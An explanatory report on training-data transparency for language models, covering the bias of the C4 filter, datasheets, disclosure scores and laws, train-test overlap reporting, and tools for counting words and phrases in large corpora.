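The audit used a statistical model to estimate which variety of English each document was in. The filter removed 42% of the documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4's documents. Based on the removal rate, its share would have been only about 0.11% without the filter. The filter therefore made the shortage considerably worse, but most of the shortage existed before filtering.

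For text about minorities, they searched for 22 sets of identity terms, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "Asian American". For each set t they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a page mentioning the term and the filter removing the page:

PMI = log [ P(removed | t) / P(removed) ]

P(removed) is the share of all pages that the filter removed, about 8%, and P(removed | t) is the share among pages that mention the term. If the filter removed 32% of the pages mentioning some term, the ratio of the second to the first would be 4 and the PMI would be positive. A PMI of zero would mean the filter removed those pages at the average rate. Terms for sexual orientations, including "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the highest PMI values, ahead of terms for racial and ethnic groups.

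This calculation needs only document frequencies from before and after filtering. The original description of the filter was accurate and the list of banned words was public, but neither showed how much text about gay people the filter would remove. Publishing both sets of counts would have shown this. Counts for the finished corpus alone would not have been enough, because a reader can't tell how often "lesbian" would have occurred without the filter. They would reveal the filter's effect only on the banned words themselves, which should have counts of about zero. The absence of those words affected the tokenizer that Google built from C4 for its T5 model, which splits "sex" into "s" and "ex".

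### What the counts would have missed

Counts show that pages mentioning a term were removed, but not whether they should have been kept. Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", and found that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were therefore roughly what the filter was meant to catch. The researchers still recommend against such filters, because they remove harmless text and because whether a word is offensive depends on who uses it and where.

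Counts also don't reveal who wrote a page. Dodge and colleagues considered identifying the authors infeasible and ethically questionable, so they classified dialects instead. Their model was trained on 60 million tweets, linked by location to US census data on race and ethnicity. It may well be less reliable on web pages, which are longer and usually more formal, so the removal rates are estimates.

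Part of a text's tone can be measured by counting, but not from a list of single-word frequencies. Dodge and colleagues asked UnifiedQA, a model based on T5, 294,000 questions that made it choose between people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model's choices favoured "Jewish" 67% of the time and "Arab" 37% of the time. The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mention either word. The positive share was 73.2% for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab".

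That difference of 7.5 percentage points is consistent with the model's bias, but its size depends on which words one treats as positive or negative. With two other sentiment lists, it shrank to 2.0 and 1.4 points. It also varied by source, at 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and almost zero in Al Jazeera articles. Dodge and colleagues point out that they have not shown that the text caused the bias. They chose these two groups partly because they couldn't easily count "Black", which has many other meanings, or "African", which also appears in "African-American".

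### Documentation debt

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* introduced the term "documentation debt" for what happens when developers rely on datasets that are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. The authors argue that without documentation, nobody can properly investigate the problems that the data causes, and the people it harms have no recourse. They recommend that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as they can document within that budget.

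Taken strictly, this would rule out most of the corpora that developers use today. Biderman and colleagues considered it "impractical" to check every text in The Pile, which is small by current standards. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) came to a similar conclusion about much smaller datasets. It provides full datasheets for three of them and uses a shorter format for the rest because resources were limited. Some of the information may not exist. Bender and Friedman acknowledge that precise facts about the writers may be unavailable for web text, but they think it is still useful to say so explicitly.

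These objections are convincing for questions that require someone to read the text or trace its authors, but much weaker for word counts, which a program can produce for a whole corpus. Elazar and colleagues, who counted words in ten corpora, observe that developers typically describe how they made a corpus but not what it contains. Word counts are one of the few kinds of documentation that remain feasible as corpora grow. But Gebru and colleagues thought that automatic documentation would defeat the purpose of a datasheet, and this concern applies to word counts because a developer can publish them without thinking about whether to collect the text in the first place. A frequency report would therefore be useful alongside a datasheet but would not adequately replace it.

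Outsiders can sometimes supply part of a corpus's missing documentation later, as Bandy and Vincent did for BookCorpus. The corpus was no longer public, and they got the original files only through a security flaw in its creators' website. The individual book files contained over 170 million fewer words than the version split into sentences, and Bandy and Vincent could not fully explain the difference.

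### Datasheets in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still treat datasheets as the standard way to document a dataset. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) starts from the original questions and adds some about security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations refuse to register any training dataset that lacks a datasheet.

It is unclear how often developers of large text corpora write datasheets. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations each for datasheets and model cards (similar documents about models), but its only evidence of actual use is that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, has adopted model cards. There seems to be no census of datasheets for large corpora.

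Some developers publish detailed documentation of other kinds. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which introduced an 8-terabyte corpus of public domain and openly licensed text, has a table listing the licence for each component dataset. This helps users who are worried about copyright, but it doesn't show which subjects or people the text covers. Model documentation also has little information about the contents of training data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) found that 37 of 41 model releases adequately disclosed the size of their pretraining data, but only two adequately disclosed how much of it was in each language.

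## What developers disclose now: model reports, transparency scores and legal summaries

The European Union's and California's laws on training data concentrate on where the data came from, how much of it there is and how developers processed it. So does the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on what they disclose. Neither law requires developers to publish word frequencies, and the index gives no credit for publishing them. For many leading models, developers publish very little even about the data's origin, size and processing.

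### What the transparency criteria cover

The Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, on subjects ranging from energy use to whistleblower protection. Five concern the properties of the training data. Islam and Zaman's October 2026 audit of 41 model releases from 17 families used these five and 19 others related to pretraining. The table shows what a developer must publish to earn the point for each of these five indicators, and how many of the audited releases earned it.

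| Property | What the developer must publish | Open-weight releases (of 27) | Fully open releases (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The amount of training data, to one significant figure | 23 | 14 |
| Languages | The share of every language above 1%, and the method of identifying languages | 2 | 0 |
| Domains | The shares of the main kinds of source, such as news, code and social media | 0 | 3 |
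| External access | The name of an independent organisation with direct access to the data | 0 | 0 |
| Replicability | A list of all obtainable training data and where to get it | 0 | 14 |

None of the five indicators mentions word counts. A developer that published a complete frequency table would earn the point for size, since the counts add up to the length of the corpus, but probably no other points. A reader could estimate the share of German or French text from the counts of common words such as "und" and "les", but the language indicator requires the proportion of documents in each language.

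Replicability is the most useful of the five for anyone who wants word counts, because a person who can rebuild a corpus can count anything in it. A list of sources isn't enough to get those counts, since filtering and repetition also affect how often a word appears in training. But all 14 fully open releases also earned the three points for explaining how the developers processed the data.

The zeros for fully open models are misleading. Anyone can download their training data, yet none earned the point for external access, which requires the developer to name an organisation that has access. None earned the point for languages either, although an outsider could run a language identification program over the published text. For open-weight models, a zero more often means that outsiders can't get the information at all.

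### Scores for recent models

The average release in the audit met 8.90 of the 24 criteria. Open-weight releases averaged 5.19 and fully open ones 16.07, and the lowest fully open score (14) was above the highest open-weight score (10). Some of this gap arises because Islam and Zaman classified models as fully open partly for things that also earn points, such as published training code.

Newer models are not consistently better documented. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases from the same model family. The newer model scored lower for documentation in 11 pairs, higher in six and the same in seven. DeepSeek's first three releases each scored 6, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 3.

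The Llama models show what such a decline can mean for someone trying to estimate word frequencies. Meta's report on Llama 1 named seven sources and gave their shares of the training mix:

- Common Crawl, 67%
- C4, 15%
- GitHub, Wikipedia and books, 4.5% each
- arXiv, 2.5%
- Stack Exchange, 2%

An outsider could collect similar text from each source, count the words and weight the counts by these shares. For Llama 3.1, Meta instead reported 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Because "general knowledge" doesn't identify a source, the same method would require guessing what half of the corpus consists of. The total scores partly hide this loss, rising from 6 for Llama 2 to 8 for Llama 3.1 because Meta gave more detail about how it processed the data.

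The audit has some weaknesses. GPT-5.6 proposed the scores, and first one researcher and then the other checked them, so there are no independent ratings to compare. A release also lost points if its documentation did not explicitly say that an earlier description still applied, so some of the losses may come from careless writing. The sample includes only models with downloadable weights, which leaves out the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic, and almost all of the included models have a technical report.

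The most recent edition of the Index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on their flagship models as of May 2025, such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. The companies averaged 15% on the five data properties. Eight of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, earned no points. IBM earned all five, half of the 13 companies' combined total. Without IBM, the average would be about 8%.

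The companies did somewhat better at explaining how they acquired their data, scoring 31% on average. News organisations have reported many deals in which AI companies pay publishers for text, but only IBM disclosed which licensed sources it used.

The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. This probably exaggerates the decline in transparency, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and the researchers made several others stricter. The number of companies that submitted reports also fell, from 14 to seven, so Wan and colleagues had to search public documents for information on the other six companies they scored.

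### The European Union's public summaries

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025), which describes the template as a "common minimal baseline".

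The template has three sections. The first identifies the provider and the model and describes the types and overall size of the training data. The second lists the data sources, with separate parts for public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data, synthetic data and other sources. The third covers how the provider respected limits on text and data mining and how it removed illegal content.

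The required detail varies greatly between these parts. A provider reports the size of its text data by choosing one of three ranges, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. For scraped websites, it has to list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. That list is the most useful part of the template for estimating word frequencies, because an outsider could visit the same sites and count the words. The estimate would still be rough, since the provider doesn't have to publish the text it kept.

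The AI Act's preamble explains this emphasis on sources. The summary is meant to help people with "legitimate interests", such as copyright holders, exercise their rights, and should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed. A newspaper that wants to know whether a company scraped its website needs the domain name rather than the number of times the corpus contains "Haiti".

The obligation took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office, which oversees it, could not take enforcement action until a year later. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the rule took effect. There appears to be no public record so far of a penalty over a training summary.

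Few providers complied early. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries published by 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from a major provider, although many had updated their models since the template appeared. The Commission's guidance does not explain how to judge whether a summary is detailed enough, so Blankvoort and colleagues wrote 242 checks, 46 of which concern scraped and crawled data. They warn that some providers may fill in the template in bad faith, leaving fields blank or giving ambiguous answers.

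### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to build a generative AI system. The first deadline was 1 January 2026. The law covers systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones. Developers must publish a new summary when they substantially change a system, for example by retraining it. The law exempts some security, aviation and military systems, but not small companies or open-weight models in general.

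*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics that a summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serves the system's purpose, the kinds of data in the datasets and when the developer collected them. Developers must also say whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, whether they paid for the data, and whether they used synthetic data. The only count required is the number of data points, and a developer may give a range or an estimate if the dataset keeps changing.

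The summaries companies have published are brief. OpenAI's covers its systems together and divides their data into broad groups, including public material, partner data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI's summary for its chatbot Grok also describes broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. These descriptions would fit almost any large language model, so readers can learn very little from them about how Grok's training data differs from ChatGPT's.

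This weakens California's defence of the law, which is that the summaries help people compare AI systems and work out where biases and limitations might come from. Zhou and colleagues gave much the same reason for publishing word frequencies, and counts would be much more informative for this purpose than a phrase like "public internet data". A user could at least check whether Nigeria appears far less often in one corpus than in another.

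AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. A legislative analysis suggested that the state could enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund for monitoring and enforcement. It is less clear how much detail the state can require developers to disclose.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025 to have the law struck down. It argues that the law forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. District Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continued. He considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech, which states have more freedom to regulate, and found that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision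 by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime.

Legal experts fear that a broad ruling for xAI in the appeal could invalidate other transparency requirements, including future ones, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. At the hearing, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. A law requiring word counts would require more detail than AB 2013, so it might be harder to defend against a trade-secret claim. But it would be much less vague, because developers would know exactly what to publish.

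### Developers' reasons for secrecy

Competition is the reason xAI gives most prominently. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company calls its training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". It later argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. Judge Bernal was not persuaded, and his order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

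Word counts don't name any dataset, so one might expect this objection not to apply to them. But they can reveal the proportions in which a developer mixed its sources. If source i makes up a share s_i of the corpus, and word w has relative frequency f_i(w) in that source, then the word's frequency in the whole corpus is

f(w) = Σ s_i · f_i(w)

Suppose a corpus consists only of code and web pages, and "import" occurs 2,000 times per million words in code and 50 times per million on web pages. If the developer reports 440 occurrences per million for the whole corpus, the share of code must be (440 − 50) / (2,000 − 50) = 20%. With counts for thousands of words, a rival could estimate the shares of many sources at once, provided it had samples that resembled them. Rounding the counts would do little to prevent this, because the errors would largely average out.

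The trade-secret objection applies to aggregate counts, but less strongly than to a list of datasets. A rival that knew a fifth of a corpus was code could use that figure to help choose its own mix, but it still wouldn't have the code or know where to find it. Meta once published this kind of information for Llama 1, and the Allen Institute for AI still does for Olmo 3.

Copyright is another likely reason. Wan and colleagues believe that lawsuits against AI developers discourage transparency about training data, and mention the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle one of them. This is their explanation, not a company's, but it is plausible, because a developer that lists its sources may give evidence to the people suing it.

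This objection is stronger when the sequences counted are longer. A high count for the invented name of a character in a novel would be weak evidence that the corpus contains the novel, because reviews and fan sites also use the name. A count for an exact sentence from the novel would be much stronger evidence. Developers worried about lawsuits therefore have a better reason to withhold a searchable index of phrases than a list of single words. They can also publish statistics without releasing the licensed text itself.

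Some developers also cite safety as a reason to withhold information. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) noted that OpenAI had openly declined to be transparent. In its GPT-4 technical report that year, the company said it would not describe how it had built the training dataset, because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

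Counts of ordinary words seem unlikely to help anyone misuse a model. A complete list would be riskier, because "words" in a web corpus include phone numbers, email addresses and leaked passwords, many of which occur only a few times. A minimum count, like the 40 occurrences that Google required for its n-gram collection, would remove most of these. In a corpus of trillions of words, such a minimum would be unlikely to remove the name of any country, though it could remove the names of villages or little-known people.

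Other reasons are more mundane. Ten companies that Wan and colleagues contacted are missing from the 2025 Index. Of those that explained why, one said its team was too busy to prepare a report and another said that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses. The second explanation is odd, because the three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers.

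Wan and colleagues take the wide range of scores as evidence that secrecy is largely a choice. IBM earned every point for data, computing power and the other resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM's example shows that a company can disclose such information and stay in business, but it is weaker evidence about the developers of the most capable models, who may have more to lose. IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, a small sum by the standards of the leading companies.

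### Reporting the overlap with test questions

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) proposed a narrower disclosure in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*. A developer that publishes a model's score on a public test would either release the training data or report how much of the test appears in it. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the model solved the problems or memorized the answers. The paper compares this disclosure to the confidence intervals that statisticians are expected to publish with their results.

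Their main example is GPT-4. OpenAI reported strong results on programming problems from the website Codeforces and said the test was not contaminated. Others then found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

Developers usually measure the overlap between test questions and training data by comparing n-grams, which are short sequences of, for example, eight tokens. They search the training data for each question's n-grams and count the question as overlapping if enough of it matches. Some developers tolerate small differences between the sequences, and OpenAI compared characters instead of tokens for GPT-4.

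This method misses translations, summaries and paraphrases of a question. It also flags harmless matches, such as the letters of the alphabet in order or the standard wording "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list". Zhang and colleagues found matches like these when they compared The Pile with common tests. They point out that even a match in the standard wording can suggest that the corpus contains other questions from the same kind of exam.

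In 2024, nine of the 30 models the researchers examined met their standard. Four had public training data, and the developers of the other five had published overlap figures or removed test questions from the data beforehand. Three of the nine qualified only after the researchers contacted the developers. GPT-4 was among the nine despite the problem with Codeforces, so a published overlap analysis does not guarantee that a particular score is sound.

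Later assessments used a stricter standard, under which a developer earns the point for overlap only by giving a figure for every capability test it reports. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index and none of the 41 releases in Islam and Zaman's audit earned it. Llama 3.1 met the standard of Zhang and colleagues because Meta had published an overlap analysis, but failed the later one because the analysis left out some of the tests.

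An overlap figure is better than a word list for judging a test score. It also reveals little about the rest of the corpus, so developers have less reason to keep it secret. But it covers only the tests that the developer chose to report. A hospital that wants to know whether a model was trained on much text about a rare disease could look up the disease's name in a frequency table, but an overlap report would help only if one of the tests covered that disease.

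Zhang and colleagues first tried to get developers to agree on a common method, with shared tests and software. Few developers other than Writer, Meta and Cohere showed any interest, which the researchers attribute to a lack of incentives. The researchers then settled for asking each developer to use its own method. To publish comparable word counts, developers would similarly have to agree on how to split text into words and whether to count repeated documents. They would have even less incentive to do so, because a low overlap figure makes a company's test score more credible, while publishing a word count has no such obvious benefit.

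## Counting words in open corpora and releasing the results

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which made Olmo 3, publishes the text it trains its models on. Outsiders can therefore count words in that text without waiting for companies to agree on a method, and Ai2's researchers have built most of the tools they need. With these tools, counting takes fairly little compute, even in corpora of trillions of words. It is harder to decide exactly what to count and how much detail a developer can publish without giving away the text.

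### Adding up counts in parallel

The simplest way to count words is to read the whole corpus once and keep a running total for each word. A single processor would take a very long time to do this for terabytes of text, so Elazar and colleagues use map-reduce, which splits the corpus into parts, counts the words in each part separately and adds up the results. For the three ferry sentences, three processors could each count one sentence.

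| Word | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| harbour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| ferry | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The processors work independently until their counts are added together at the end, so doubling their number roughly halves the time. Elazar and colleagues analysed more than 35 terabytes of text this way, using a machine with 224 processors and 882 gigabytes of memory.

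Memory is a tighter limit than time. Long sequences rarely repeat, so a table of 10-grams can need almost as many rows as the corpus has words. Elazar and colleagues therefore replace each 10-gram with a hash, a number calculated from its text, and keep the counts in a table of fixed size. Occasionally two different 10-grams get the same number, and the table then has only their combined count. This error always makes counts too high and matters most for rare sequences. A phrase that occurs once would look common if it shared a number with one that occurs 50,000 times. The method works well enough for listing the most common phrases, but it would be a poor way to check whether a particular sentence is in a corpus.

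Even an accurate n-gram count can be misleading if the n-grams overlap. A run of ten question marks occurs about 9 million times in C4, but a single line of 30 question marks contains 21 such runs, so the number of separate places where they appear must be much lower.

### Counting any phrase with a suffix array

A table of counts covers only the sequences its compiler chose to include, and there are too many to include them all. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) puts the size of a full 5-gram table for 1.4 trillion tokens at 28 terabytes. Longer sequences are far more numerous. The documents indexed in the paper average 857 tokens, and a document of that length contains about 368,000 sequences of one or more tokens, or more than 2 quadrillion across 6 billion documents. The paper's tool, infini-gram, sorts the text in advance and computes any count when a user requests it, so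 it doesn't need to store the counts.

The sorting uses suffixes. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text, so a text of ten words has ten suffixes. The second ferry sentence, "The second ferry reached the harbour after the first ferry", has these suffixes in alphabetical order:

| Rank | Starting position | Suffix | Word before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | after the first ferry | harbour |
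| 2 | 10 | ferry | first |
| 3 | 3 | ferry reached the harbour… | second |
| 4 | 9 | first ferry | the |
| 5 | 6 | harbour after the first… | the |
| 6 | 4 | reached the harbour after… | ferry |
| 7 | 2 | second ferry reached the… | the |
| 8 | 8 | the first ferry | after |
| 9 | 5 | the harbour after the… | reached |
| 10 | 1 | the second ferry reached… | (none) |

The suffix array is the column of starting positions: 7, 10, 3, 9, 6, 4, 2, 8, 5, 1. Sorting puts suffixes that begin with the same words next to each other. Those beginning with "the" have ranks 8 to 10, so "the" occurs 10 − 8 + 1 = 3 times. Only the suffix at rank 9 begins with "the harbour", so that phrase occurs once.

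A program can find the start of a block without reading the whole list. To look for "the", it starts near the middle, at rank 5. That suffix begins with "harbour", which comes before "the" alphabetically, so the program can ignore ranks 1 to 5. It then tries rank 8, which begins with "the", and rank 7, which doesn't, so the block starts at rank 8. It finds the end of the block the same way. Each step halves what is left to search, so a corpus a thousand times larger takes only about ten more steps, and a trillion tokens take about 40.

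Infini-gram sorts by token number rather than alphabetically, but any fixed order keeps identical sequences together. Its index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the suffix array. Liu, Min and colleagues indexed RedPajama, a 1.4-trillion-token public imitation of the Llama 1 training data, in about 48 hours on one machine. Counting a sequence then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, even if it is 1,000 tokens long. The suffix array also gives the location of every match, so the tool can show what comes next. In one of their corpora, "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" occurs 42 times, and the next token is always "Approach".

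Counts from separate indexes can be added or subtracted. If a developer removes some documents, it can index those alone and subtract their counts from the original counts, which is much faster than indexing the whole corpus again.

An infini-gram index is several times as large as the text it covers. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 44% of the size of the text by using the FM-index, a method biologists use to search genomes. The FM-index stores a compressed form of the last column in the table above and only a sample of the starting positions. That column is enough for counting. The only suffix beginning with "harbour" is at rank 5, and the word before it is "the", so "the harbour" occurs once. The real index also works backwards through a search term, but one byte at a time. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one machine. Searching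 is slower than with an infini-gram index, taking up to 0.4 seconds for a short string and up to 25 seconds for one of 1,000 bytes.

### Counting in training sequences

These tools search documents, but a model trains on sequences of a fixed length, and a long document usually spans several of them. Two names at opposite ends of a long article may never appear in the same training sequence. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, needed accurate co-occurrence counts to study how models represent facts, so they wrote Batch Search, a program that goes through the training sequences themselves. Searching for about 10,000 terms in the roughly 2 trillion tokens of Dolma, the corpus behind Ai2's earlier OLMo models, took about a day on 900 processors.

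Merullo and colleagues' co-occurrence counts were close to the whole-document counts from the search tool of Elazar and colleagues. When they plotted their counts against the tool's, the line of best fit had a slope of 0.94. Counting in whole documents therefore gave somewhat higher numbers, but the difference would hardly matter in a public frequency report.

The greater advantage of Batch Search is that it can show how often a term had occurred by any stage of training, such as after the first 41 billion tokens. This requires the exact order of the training data, which Ai2 provides for its OLMo models. Merullo and colleagues could not get this order for GPT-J, a model trained on The Pile, so they counted in whole documents instead. Batch Search produces exposure counts because it covers the sequences actually used in training.

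### Matching a model's output to its training text

Ai2 also uses its counts in a public tool. OLMoTrace takes an answer from one of Ai2's models, highlights the parts that occur word for word in the training text, and shows the documents that contain them. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, report that it searches 3.2 billion documents, including post-training data, and takes about 4.5 seconds for an average-length answer. It runs on a machine with 64 processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage.

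An infini-gram index finds the longest matching sequences in the answer, but many of them are just common turns of phrase. To pick out the distinctive ones, OLMoTrace multiplies the relative frequencies of a sequence's tokens:

P(sequence) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₖ)

It keeps the sequences with the lowest products, about 23 of them for an answer of 458 tokens. Four tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus have a product of 10⁻⁸, while three tokens that each make up 0.01% have a product of 10⁻¹², so the shorter sequence counts as more distinctive. A language model rated 57% of the top documents as relevant in an earlier version that kept the longest sequences, and 64% when frequencies were used instead. This is a practical use for the simplest kind of frequency table, which has one number for each token in the vocabulary.

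Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. Exact matching also misses edited copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables. OLMoTrace did better than the paper's own method on 7-token extracts, but much worse on extracts longer than 15 tokens, because every renamed variable interrupts the match. A count of zero for a long sequence is therefore weak evidence that a corpus lacks the passage, since the corpus may contain a slightly different version.

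### The n-gram counts for Dolma 3

In October 2026, researchers from the University of Washington and Ai2 released n-gram counts for the whole Dolma 3 pretraining corpus. They counted sequences of up to six tokens in Dolma 3 Mix, the version Ai2 prepared for training Olmo 3. This version reflects how Ai2 sampled and repeated sources, so the counts are probably the closest thing yet to a frequency report for a recent model.

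The release accompanying *The Count* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026) was meant to make language models more efficient, not to provide transparency. At each point in a text, the method looks up which tokens most often follow the last few tokens in the corpus and gives the model this information as an extra input. The table of counts can be stored in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper than the memory of the graphics processors that run the model. In tests on models with up to about a billion parameters, a standard model needed 46% to 89% more computation to predict text as well as a model using the counts. This gives developers a reason to compile word counts, although a company could use such a table without publishing it.

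The data is not very convenient for finding how often a corpus mentions a place or a disease. It consists of token counts, so if the tokenizer splits a name into three tokens, a reader has to look up all three in order. A name with more than six tokens is too long to look up.

The main table in the experiments takes up 797 gigabytes but also leaves out a great deal. It includes only sequences of preceding tokens that occur at least 265 times, and it lists at most 32 next tokens for each. Before building it, Magnusson and colleagues also dropped all sequences of four to six tokens that occur fewer than seven times. These omissions are sensible for predicting text, because rare sequences seldom help, but they remove some of the most useful rows for a reader checking the coverage of little-known places.

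### Choices that change a count

Elazar and colleagues split text into words by the rules of the Unicode standard. These rules leave "can't" whole but split "African-American" at the hyphen, which adds one to the count for "African". RedPajama has 1.02 trillion words by these rules and 1.4 trillion tokens under the Llama 2 tokenizer. A word that occurs a million times in RedPajama therefore has a relative frequency of 0.98 per million words or 0.71 per million tokens.

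Infini-gram mini avoids tokenizers by searching the raw bytes of the text, but a search for "port" also finds "airport" and "important". Adding a space on each side of the word excludes these but also misses every "port" followed by a comma or a full stop.

Capitals pose a similar problem. A list that ignores them counts the country and the bird together as "turkey". A list that keeps them mostly separates the two, but it also splits ordinary words into two rows, since "harbour" becomes "Harbour" at the start of a sentence. Keeping capitals is still better for publication, because a reader can add two rows together but can't split a combined one.

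Duplicates can greatly raise a word's count. The web corpus OSCAR contains 1.8 million copies of a notice telling visitors that they must be registered to log in, and each copy adds at least one to the count for "registered". In The Pile, 139 million documents belong to 64.6 million groups of identical texts. Keeping one document from each group would remove about 74 million documents, or 35% of the corpus. If a model trained on all the copies, the count should include them. But counting how many different texts mention a word requires removing duplicates first, and comparing whole documents finds only exact duplicates. C4 has no exact duplicates, yet it includes many pages from a telephone directory site that differ in little more than the phone number.

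A word can also be concentrated in a few documents without any duplication. The lexicographer Adam Kilgarriff called such words "whelks" because few texts mention the sea snail, but a text about whelks mentions them constantly. "Gastric" is an example in the British National Corpus, and *Robust frequency lists* gives others. "Hon" is among the corpus's 1,000 most frequent words because some texts use it repeatedly as a title, as in "the Hon Mrs Wills". Sharoff's cap reduces its count from 10,709 to 378, and that of the name "Athelstan" from 1,061 to 15. In the Wikipedia text used for BERT, "pomeranian" is more frequent than "hypothetical".

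Web corpora contain some extremely long documents. The longest in The Pile is an encyclopedia of the social sciences with 28 million words, about one ten-thousandth of the corpus. If a technical term occurs 1,000 times in the corpus, all of those occurrences could be in this one book.

Publishing document frequencies would add only one column and would show readers which words have high counts because a few documents repeat them. Capping the counts takes more preparation. Sharoff's program requires the number of times each word occurs in each document, and a developer who saved only the totals could not recover those numbers from them. Capped counts give a better idea of how common a word is in the language, but they should not replace raw counts, because a model trained on the British National Corpus would still process every occurrence of "gastric", including those above the cap.

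### Statistics for text that a developer cannot release

Ai2 can let anyone check its counts against the text. Developers that license text from publishers usually can't do this, but they can still describe the text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) presents Soofi S, a model built by a German consortium with government funding. Outsiders can obtain all of its pretraining data except Genios, a licensed archive of newspapers and trade journals.

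For Genios, Droste and colleagues give statistics instead. It has about 57.6 billion words in 193.1 million articles, which appeared in 916 publications between 2010 and 2025. They also list the ten largest publications, with the number and average length of their articles. The *Rheinische Post* comes first, with 5.48 million articles averaging 220 words.

They also report how much of the training mix came from each source. Genios made up 1.3% of the text prepared for the first phase of training, which included each article twice. That phase used about 20 trillion of the 23 trillion tokens prepared for it, and the later phases did not include Genios, so the model processed each article about 1.7 times on average. Anyone who knew how often a word occurs in Genios could multiply that number by 1.7 to estimate the archive's contribution to the word's exposure count.

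These statistics describe the articles' sources, dates and lengths but not their words, so they can't show whether the newspapers wrote much about Nigeria or a rare disease. A table of common words would fill this gap, if the licence allowed one. Droste and colleagues say that outsiders can reconstruct about 99% of the training mix. In principle, a researcher could count the words in that part and add the figures for Genios, without access to the Genios articles.

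Google Books Ngrams is a well-known precedent for publishing counts without the text. It covers millions of scanned books, many of them still in copyright, and gives yearly counts for words and phrases of up to five words. Google includes only words and phrases that occur at least 40 times in the collection. Users can trace the rise of the word "television" over the twentieth century but can't read a recent novel from the counts.

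### How rare phrases can reveal a text

A count of 3 million for "harbour" combines so many documents that it reveals nothing about any one of them. A sequence of ten words with a count of 1 is a piece of somebody's text. With enough overlapping pieces, a reader can put the text back together. Suppose that a table lists these trigrams, each with a count of 1:

- after the first
- harbour after the
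- reached the harbour
- the first ferry
- the harbour after

No other trigram ends with "reached the", so "reached the harbour" must come first. The next must begin with "the harbour", the one after that with "harbour after", and so on. The result is "reached the harbour after the first ferry".

This would seldom work with trigrams from a large corpus, because many different words follow "the harbour". Longer sequences have fewer continuations. Liu, Min and colleagues took documents from outside a 360-billion-token index and, at each point in the text, measured the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that also appeared in the index. The median was six tokens. A seven-token sequence is therefore often unique to one document, and a complete table of such sequences would let a reader reconstruct much of the corpus. Publishing such a table for a copyrighted novel would be almost the same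 as publishing the novel, whereas a list of its single words would be no substitute for reading it.

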